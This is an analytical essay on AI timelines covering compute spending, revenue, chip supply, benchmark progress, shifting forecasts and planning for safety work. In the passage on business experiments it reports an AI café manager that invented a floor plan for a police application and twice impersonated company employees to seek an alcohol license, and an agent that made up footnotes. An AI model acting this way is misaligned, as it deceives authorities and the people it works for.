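The next table shows how growth in spending translates into growth in compute if prices keep falling by 30% a year.

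| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute bought | OOMs a year | Years for each further OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 3-fold | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 2.4-fold | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 30%, the usual threshold for explosive economic growth | 1.9-fold | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 3%, roughly normal world growth | 1.5-fold | 0.17 | 6.0 |

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose companies triple their compute purchases every year and then freeze their budgets. Falling prices would still let them buy 43% more compute each year. The total stock would almost double in the first year and be 12 times larger after five, versus 243 times larger if it had kept tripling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore predicts no sudden "wall" if compute growth slows around 2029.

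### The revenue that would justify it

Wiblin's rule of thumb is that $600 billion of investment has to bring in about $600 billion of revenue a year, because chips have a limited lifespan. The exact figure depends on that lifespan, the interest rate and the share of revenue left to pay for hardware.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost 60% of its revenue. Some of that money covers electricity and the cloud companies' profits, so the illustration below assumes that half of what customers pay for AI goes toward buying hardware. At 8% interest, repaying $1 in equal yearly installments costs 22 cents a year over six years, or 39 cents a year over three. Each year's revenue has to cover the installments on that year's purchases and on older chips still in use.

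| Year | Spending if it grows 2.1-fold a year | Revenue needed if chips last six years | Revenue needed if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.6 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| 2029 | $5.6 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $7.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $11.7 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $15.4 trillion |
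| 2031 | $24.5 trillion | $20.0 trillion | $32.4 trillion |

Revenue would have to more than double every year until 2031. NVIDIA's sales grew at about that pace over the past year, but Erdil expects such growth to slow. The latest run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic total about $131 billion, roughly a quarter of the lower figure for 2026. In July, Wiblin thought the two companies were on track for more than $200 billion by the end of the year.

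This comparison overstates the gap, because other businesses also pay for AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Google and Meta, for example, use many of their chips to select advertisements and recommend content. But these older businesses can't fund spending that doubles every year. Google's search revenue grew by only 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

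Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May 2026. That leaves more than 70 cents of each dollar of revenue for research, training and other costs. Margins this high may not last once chips are plentiful and competitors can offer similar models for less.

The evidence on chip lifetimes is also encouraging for investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes in its accounts that servers last six years, and Wiblin notes that many AI chips still run at full capacity after six to eight years. Rents for the H100, a chip from 2022, are rising when they would normally be falling. However, these chips are valuable because compute is scarce. If purchases tripled every year, this year's chips would supply 729 times as much compute as those bought six years earlier, so even slight excess demand would keep the old ones in use.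 Their continued use doesn't show that today's much larger purchases will hold their value as well.

### Spending and borrowing in 2026

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this was for AI; Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

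That would be an increase of about 37%. If prices fell by 30%, the companies could buy about twice as much compute as in 2026, but not three times as much. Amazon forecasts that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years, which is also well short of doubling every year.

The companies have little spare cash for faster growth. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes how investors reacted. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its earnings and revenue missed expectations, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Microsoft's rose by about 4% after it reported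 strong cloud growth and said that demand still exceeded supply. Investors seem willing to accept enormous spending as long as the rest of the business does well.

Some of the future spending is already committed. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its expected capital spending for 2026. The commitments cover several years and include energy as well as equipment. They make a sudden collapse in spending less likely, but would increase losses if revenue fell short.

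AI developers can also borrow to pay for compute. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt associated with the plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this to a company created to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the lenders with this protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who are also repaid last, required 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion of the debt, which Google conditionally supports, pays for five data centers.

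Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, but The Information called capital the main bottleneck in an article introducing a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies. Both could be right, since a company without a backer like Google or Broadcom has to pay more to borrow. Such backers' guarantees would also reassure lenders less if the loans were in the trillions of dollars. Google and Broadcom also earn money from the AI boom, so a fall in AI revenue would hurt the borrower, the guarantor and the resale value of the chips at the same time.

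The Information put the total investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion, based on a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data center demand. Annual spending would add up to that total if it grew a little over 40% a year from $600 billion. Tripling compute every year would require about $22 trillion from 2026 through 2030.

### Chips, memory and power

More spending cannot quickly increase the supply of lithography machines, which print chips. Wiblin reports that the number of these machines grows by only 20% a year, even during the AI boom. AI compute has grown much faster, partly because chips keep improving and partly because manufacturers have shifted production capacity from phones and other products to AI.

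Chip production can shift from other uses to AI only once. In April 2025, Patel estimated that AI used about 5% of the most advanced chip production, so taking over the remaining 95% would multiply AI's supply by 20, or 1.3 OOMs. After that, if the number of chipmaking machines kept growing by 20% a year and chip performance by 35%, compute would grow 1.6-fold a year, or 0.21 OOMs. This calculation is rough, since better chips can take more machine time to make, but the result is close to the 0.2 OOMs a year at which compute would reach Erdil's estimate for 2045.

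Shortages of other components have eased more quickly. In 2024, Sevilla told Filan that a shortage of equipment for packaging chips with their memory was limiting H100 production. Memory's share of AI chip component costs then rose from 52% in 2024 to 63% in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Yet Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Across the industry, yearly growth in new computing capacity has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold recently, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next chips.

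Electricity has not stopped the expansion either. AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### When growth might slow

Forecasters have wrongly predicted a slowdown before. In 2022 CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, expected growth in computing power to slow and advised researchers to rely less on it. Instead, spending accelerated after ChatGPT appeared later that year.

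In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip production could support a training run of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP by 2030. The range was wide because the number of available chips might be from 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents. Its 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, still considered it feasible for compute, investment and energy use to follow their trends until 2030. It named changes in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Neither report argued that these trends could continue through the 2030s.

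Around the time of the update, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave a reason to expect an earlier slowdown. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one expansion before they fund a much larger one. Epoch AI therefore estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would push the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

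Leading developers have not slowed down yet. The calculation assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI later found that its spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Investors evidently didn't wait for returns, but this is only a partial test, because no developer has yet reached the scale of about $300 billion at which it would have to wait for new chip factories.

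Developers can also keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's example, their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% in five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the whole industry's. For it to keep quadrupling, world spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

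Longer training runs are another temporary source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that runs had lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, and that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer could get a better model by starting later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expected developers to reach this limit around 2027. After that, most growth would have to come from more chips.

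### A plateau, or automation that pays for more compute

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) projects that if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding will no longer sustain the pace of growth in pretraining compute, and developers will need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth. The figures above give a similar result, since 0.17 OOMs a year would add 3.4 OOMs from 2030 to 2050.

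Partial automation could prevent this plateau. If AI took over a large share of paid work, the revenue could pay for more chips before AI was able to do the rest. GATE relies on this feedback, but its planner invests long before the revenue arrives. In the earlier table, even if chips last six years, paying for them would take $4.5 trillion of revenue in 2029, or 23% of what people earn for remote work.

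Low prices would make this much harder. If AI companies charged 3% of the cost of human labor, the figure Redwood Research found for successful software tasks, they would earn only $1.5 trillion from replacing every paid worker in the world. That would justify the table's spending for 2027 but not for 2028. AI companies would have to charge much more or sell vast amounts of work that nobody pays people to do now.

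In the nearer term, the revenue needed per AI agent doesn't look impossible. According to Epoch AI, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. If chips last six years, these agents would need to earn $1 trillion in 2027, or between $6,000 and $31,000 each. The average human worker earns about $14,000 a year, and an agent can work around the clock. The estimate optimistically assumes that all this memory runs agents that earn revenue, but developers also need much of it for training and research.

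Faster economic growth alone would not keep compute tripling. If the world economy grew by 30% a year and AI's share of spending stayed the same, each tenfold increase in compute would still take 3.7 years. Compute could grow faster only if AI took a rising share of output or automation made chips cheaper more quickly. Robots that build chip factories could speed up the fall in chip prices, which is one reason Erdil expects the feedback to become strong only after AI has automated much of the economy.

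The effect on the date depends on algorithmic progress as well as money. In the earlier illustration, effective compute was 1e31.5 in 2030, five OOMs short of the median requirement. If compute then grew by 0.17 OOMs a year and algorithms improved by 70% a year, as GATE assumes at the start, effective compute would grow by 0.4 OOMs a year and the median date would be about 2042. If revenue could keep compute tripling each year, the date would be about 2037. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the date would be about 2035 even with flat spending. Continued algorithmic progress could therefore matter more than growth in spending, unless Erdil is right that algorithms improve quickly only while compute is growing fast.

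Erdil expects growth to slow well before broad automation. In 2025 he called spending of $10 trillion a year on data centers in 2045 "generous", but reaching that level would now take growth of only about 15% a year from the four large companies' 2026 budgets. Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027 implies growth of 37%, and at that annual rate spending would reach $10 trillion in about 2034. Besiroglu also doubted that the economy could sustain the recent pace for more than another three or four orders of magnitude. Wiblin expects slower progress after 2030 unless AI has made something new possible by then, although he thinks the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if current trends last another couple of years.

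Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate AI research before 2030, while developers can still expand their compute quickly. On their median forecasts, a plateau in spending would come too late to prevent full automation. A plateau matters more in their slower scenarios, because if AI research still needs people in 2030, developers will have to close the remaining gaps while their compute grows much more slowly.

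## How AI capabilities in 2025 and 2026 compared with what forecasters expected

A slowdown in compute after 2030 matters less if AI can do most of a remote worker's job by then. In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu gave Patel several examples of what AI still could not do: earn far more revenue, book a flight, finish an unfamiliar video game, carry out long tasks outside software, and come up with an interesting mathematical idea. Later results can be compared with these examples.

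### A flight, a game and a mathematical idea

Erdil said that the agents of early 2025 could not book a flight properly but would probably be able to by the end of the year. It is unclear whether he was right, partly because he did not say how reliable they would have to be. In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI tested agents on a similar browser task, copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack, which takes a person about two hours. Claude failed to select the whole text and at one point read the document one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. Agents like these might have managed a simple flight booking, but probably not dependably. Success at booking flights would have been little evidence about timelines, since Erdil expected it and still forecast full automation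 in 2045.

Besiroglu's video game test was much harder. The AI would have to download a game released after its training data ended, with no tutorials or earlier versions to learn from, and play it to the end. Besiroglu said this would change his mind substantially. No AI is known to have done it. According to Epoch AI, agents had become much better at *Pokémon* by February 2026, but that game doesn't meet the test's conditions because there is plenty of advice online about how to play it.

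Vending-Bench 2 is in some ways a closer match. A model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can running a simulated vending machine business. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that models now finished with around $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, while the benchmark's creators thought a good human player could make more than $60,000. The models seldom stopped to work out what the game rewarded, an essential skill in any unfamiliar game. But the gap may exaggerate their weakness, because the best strategy includes persuading suppliers to give them stock almost for free, and some newer models do worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

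AI has clearly passed the mathematical test. Erdil had said that reasoning models, despite their enormous knowledge, had never produced a concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting, or even noticed that something in one field resembled something in another. In May 2026 an OpenAI model made a connection of this kind when it disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, the model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded, using a technique from a very different branch of mathematics. Few mathematicians had been looking for a disproof, because most thought the conjecture was true.

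All the ingredients of that result were already in the mathematical literature. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, went further. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

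In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. Erdil had asked for something worth a few lines in a Sunday magazine, so these proofs far exceed his standard.

These results remove one item from the list of missing abilities. Erdil and Besiroglu can reasonably say that Moravec's paradox predicted early success in mathematics, but it did not lead them to expect new mathematical constructions within 18 months. Besiroglu had cited the lack of new concepts as an example of what still separated AI from real researchers.

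### Time horizons

To calculate a time horizon, METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains. METR uses an S-shaped curve, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as t grows. If β is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

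The longest time horizon of any AI model was about an hour in March 2025. A month later, Patel told Erdil that horizons were doubling every seven months. At that rate, the longest would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. With a seven-month doubling time, horizons would have reached 27 hours in December 2027.

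The two measurements used different tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. The new tasks are harder, but their answers are still easy to check. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which partly answers Erdil's objection that METR's tests consisted of compact problems with clear measures of success.

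*METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it used a sizable share of their compute. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, growth was still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

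Forecasters with short timelines also underestimated the pace. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, assuming the length of tasks it could do at that reliability doubled every 170 days. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long tasks in about 2.6 years, in early 2028.

Cotra's forecasts show that forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's 27 hours is close to her original number and far below the new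 one. The comparison is imperfect because she was forecasting performance on METR's older type of task, but it is a reason not to replace a forecast too readily after one surprising result.

Cotra also questioned what very long horizons would mean, since most year-long software projects consist of shorter pieces, whereas several people cannot usefully share a one-hour bug fix. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents might divide a project of almost any length into pieces for others to complete. She doubted this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The argument somewhat supports forecasters who expect horizons to grow faster and faster, but mainly for software, where the pieces are easiest to specify and check.

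### Paid projects, office work and shops

Erdil's forecast depends more on work outside software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects from fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, and measures how often their work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered.

Other tests cover different kinds of office work. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years of experience. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations to measure how often AI does text-based job tasks acceptably. AA-Briefcase tests AI on a month of work in areas such as product management, based on thousands of disorganized files and conflicting demands from colleagues.

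| Test | What it measures | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | How often judges prefer AI's answer to an expert's | About 40% (September 2025) | Over 95% (July 2026) |
| Text-based job tasks | Success on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours | About 60% (spring 2024) | Over 70% (summer 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
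| AA-Briefcase | Month-long projects with every part completed | | About 3% (July 2026) |

The GDPval and AA-Briefcase figures come from Wiblin, who notes that people judged GDPval's original answers and AI judged the later ones. Human judges might have rated the later answers lower. GDPval also tests separate tasks, and a model that does each one well might still be unable to run a whole project.

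In the latest Remote Labor Index results, which Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21%. Much of the year's gain therefore depends on a single model, but even 21% would have been a large improvement on the best result of 2025. This test is also much closer than METR's to the long tasks outside software that Besiroglu had in mind.

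Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends continue, AI will have success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a "minimally sufficient quality". They describe AI as improving gradually across many tasks at once, rather than suddenly automating a few. Their projection still falls short of Erdil's forecast, which requires AI to do all remote work.

AI has done less well in experiments with real businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put them in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold more than $10,000 of coffee and pastries. It also forgot some orders, made up a floor plan for an application to the police, and twice impersonated Andon Labs employees to try to get an alcohol license. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two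 months. The shop's AI manager handled daily business fairly well but did little strategic planning, and the shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

The invented floor plan is better evidence of incompetence than the lost money, because many cafés run by people fail too. In another long-running experiment, the AI Village, agents raised $2,000 for charity and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. They had improved a great deal since earlier years, when they tended to forget what they were doing, but they still spent too much time planning instead of carrying out their plans.

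Wiblin reported on these experiments in July 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. One new model roughly doubled scores on the Remote Labor Index, so newer agents would probably do better in a shop too. Wiblin thought one of the most important open questions was whether AI was improving faster on clean tasks or messy ones, and knew of no test that could compare the two.

### How the forecasts moved

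FutureSearch compared forecasts from researchers who had given at least two dated ones, and found that most moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Amodei all moved later, as did the combined forecast of Metaculus users. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier.

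In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, a shift about as large as Kokotajlo's. The team judged that events were unfolding about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November, however, based on its reading of METR's report on Anthropic, the team thought that one important measure, how much AI was speeding up research, was five months ahead of the scenario.

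The result surprised even Lifland and colleagues, who disclosed that Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November 2026. Several simple extrapolations, including one of the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, then led them to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. All of them now expected the milestone in 2027, although three months earlier Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

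Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Greenblatt had expected AI progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025. He changed his mind mainly in February 2026 and almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. Redwood Research also reported Cotra's medians as early 2030 for AI research parity and mid-2032 for a similar milestone in the industries that produce AI, such as chipmaking and robotics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. In the defense press, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' views that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

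Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting. He thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. He also pointed out that AI companies had been describing their internal progress for months, so the METR report should have surprised people less.

Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu appears to have published a new date since April 2025. They may still expect full labor automation around 2045, or they may have privately abandoned that forecast. Besiroglu's move to Google DeepMind doesn't show that his timeline has shortened, since people with long timelines also work at AI companies.

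The other forecasters' revisions add little evidence beyond what prompted them, because most of these forecasters read the same METR reports, try the same models and discuss them with each other. They also forecast later dates in 2025 and then earlier ones in 2026, which suggests that their dates depend heavily on the last few months of news.

### Which results favor an earlier date

Several results fit a forecast of full automation in either 2030 or 2045. Erdil expected agents to book flights and AI to do well at coding and other tasks with clear answers. The AI's failures in running a café also fit both dates. Erdil predicted in 2023 that AI would be very valuable while keeping bizarre weaknesses, and someone who expects full automation in 2030 would not expect an AI to run a café well in 2026 either.

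The speed of improvement outside software is more informative, as computer use illustrates. In February 2026 Epoch AI noted that METR's time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, and gave the example of a five-hour horizon shrinking to three minutes. A three-minute horizon would have to double 11.7 times to reach a working month, or about 167 hours.

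| Doubling time for computer-use tasks | When the 50% horizon reaches a month |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months, METR's recent rate for mostly software tasks | Mid-2029 |
| 6 months, the rate Epoch AI reported for computer use | Late 2031 |
| 12 months | Late 2037 |
| 20 months | 2045 |

A large gap between clean and messy work therefore does not imply a late date if AI improves at similar rates on both. But the rates may differ. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress since the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The table also stops well short of Erdil's event, because a 50% success rate on month-long tasks leaves a lot of work that AI cannot do.

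The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence so far that progress outside software can be fast. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, a roughly 27-fold increase in the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Another increase of that size would take the score to about 95% by the end of 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from two results, but someone who expected full automation in 2045 would have had little reason to predict such a jump. The result is evidence for the earlier date. The new mathematical constructions also support it, though less strongly because mathematics is so far from ordinary office work.

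Erdil could still be right if the last part of the work is much harder to automate than the rest. The Epoch AI researcher who tested the agents expected something similar in his own job. He gave AI about an even chance of doing all three of his test tasks by early 2029, but thought he would then move to other work that AI could not yet do and keep his job for several more years. He also warned that people often discover obstacles to automation only when they reach them.

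If this happens on a large scale, scores on the Remote Labor Index should level off well below 100% in 2027 or 2028, and agents should still fail at most month-long office projects. If agents keep improving quickly on both and one also finishes a new game without help, full automation would take until 2045 only if there were obstacles that none of these tests had revealed.

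## What a 20-year timeline would change for AI safety and governance

Researchers, funders and governments have to choose what to work on before anyone knows whether full automation is three years away or twenty. The date matters little for some of these choices, since a good method for checking what an AI model is doing would be useful in any year. It matters much more for projects that take years to produce results or that depend on current conditions lasting.

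### What more time allows

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which developers fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high school students is much more valuable if automation comes later, because the students have time to become researchers. Donors would also have time to support candidates for state offices who may later win national ones. Building an AI safety community in China is another option for longer timelines, because it would take a long time and China is more likely to lead AI development by 2045. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if the date is 2027.

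Legislators would also have time to correct their mistakes. EU legislators drafted the AI Act when pretraining made up nearly all training compute, which stopped being true within a few years. A government could revise such a law several times in twenty years, but would get perhaps one attempt in three.

Treaties take time because each side needs a way to check on the other. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could prove they were giving up bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes would see them. Ord thinks people find such methods only after years of thought, and suggests that rival countries could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in a similar way.

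Twenty years would also make much current work obsolete. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Ord points out that transformers did not exist nine years earlier. By 2035 other companies may lead the industry, and US export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. Research on the quirks of one model, or a good relationship with one company's leaders, could be worth little by then.

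Drastic measures are harder to justify if full labor automation is 20 years away. Patel gave the example of nationalizing AI development to control a software-only singularity, which makes sense only if one particular view of the future is right.

### Jobs and income before full automation

On a slow path, AI would take over many tasks long before it could do all of them, so labor policy would become urgent well before 2045. Erdil expects wages to rise at first, because people would earn more for the parts of their work that AI could not do. Eventually AI would be able to do those parts too, and wages would fall. He thinks people would own so much capital by then that they would still be better off.

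Whether people could live without wages after full automation depends on who owns the capital. For example, a worker who saves 10% of a constant wage for twenty years, at a 5% return after inflation, accumulates about 3.3 years' wages. The yearly return on those savings replaces only a sixth of the wage, compared with less than 3% after five years of saving. Explosive growth would probably raise returns far above 5%, but people without savings would still need another source of income, such as public payments funded by taxes on capital.

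Governments have a reason to act early on labor automation. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that while ordinary people are still powerful consumers, companies have more incentive to build AI that assists workers. If AI displaces enough workers, that consumer market may disappear. Displaced workers would still have votes, however, and Ord thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI a popular policy.

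### The argument for favoring early dates

Some people argue that early dates deserve more attention than their probability alone suggests. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives two reasons. If AGI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its risks, so each person's contribution counts for more. Plans for the near future are also more likely to fit, because the near future is easier to predict. Preparing for an early date can also help if AGI arrives later, because the researchers trained in the process can move on to other problems.

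The main counter-argument is that resources grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be 6 to 56 times as large after the 18 years from 2027 to 2045. One more researcher in 2045 would therefore matter less, but this growth favors recruiting and teaching now, since they cause some of it.

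A small example shows how probability and leverage combine. Suppose a foundation divides its effort between urgent work, which helps only if full automation arrives within ten years, and slow work, which helps only if it arrives later. Erdil gives the early case a 30% chance. If s is the share of effort that goes to urgent work, and a given amount of effort achieves k times as much in the early case, then:

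expected benefit = 0.3 × k × f(s) + 0.7 × f(1 − s)

The function f describes how the benefit grows with effort. The table gives the value of s with the highest expected benefit under three assumptions about f.

| k | Benefit proportional to effort | Each doubling of effort adds the same benefit | Four times the effort doubles the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 16% |
| 2 | 0% | 46% | 42% |
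| 3 | 100% | 56% | 62% |
| 5 | 100% | 68% | 82% |

If benefits are proportional to effort, the foundation should fund only one kind of work, and that should be urgent work if k is above 2.3. Diminishing returns are a more realistic assumption, because the best projects get funding first, and under that assumption the foundation should fund a mixture. In the third column, urgent work should get more than 30% of the budget, its probability of being needed, whenever k is above 1. In the last column, this is true only when k is above about 1.5.

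Giving the early case a 50% chance after the evidence of 2026 would also raise the urgent share, from 46% to 67%, if k is 2 and the third column's assumption holds.

These shares describe everyone's effort combined. If 80% of the field already did urgent work, an extra hour of slow work would be worth almost five times as much as an extra hour of urgent work, using the original 30% estimate and the same k and assumption.

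MacAskill and Taylor add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Each of them estimated the chance of a near-best future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that enough people with good values have influence, and that they neither settle on bad ideas nor fail to compromise. For 2027, MacAskill's figures give:

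0.801 × 0.985 × 0.160 × 0.345 ≈ 0.044

Taylor's result was 0.21, almost five times higher. Both got their highest value for 2035, 29% above the 2027 value for Taylor and 54% above for MacAskill. They thought that a sudden transition in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power, but that authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045. They also warned that they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

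Their practical advice depends less on these numbers. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on early dates. Donors should plan for dates closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover should tentatively plan for dates around 2045.

### Planning for a range of dates

Ord argues that nobody should plan around a forecast's median date. Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at almost all mental work. Ord calculates that it gave a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next term and 37% later. A plan that worked only if such AI arrived during the next term would therefore fail about two times in three.

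Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He considers a narrower forecast unreasonable because experts disagree so much and most of them are individually so unsure. He warns officials against choosing whichever date suits them, just as a mayor told of a 20% chance of a volcanic eruption shouldn't plan as if there will be none. Waiting for certainty would also be a mistake, because it will probably come too late for careful action.

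Uncertainty about timelines reduces the value of slow projects by less than people might expect. Ord gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, about the time a book needs to have an effect, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value. If the yearly chance of full automation is constant and fits Erdil's forecast, a five-year project has an 84% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has a 70% chance. If the median is only five years away, those chances fall to 50% and 25%. Even then, a slow project could be the better choice if it would achieve ten times as much as a faster one.

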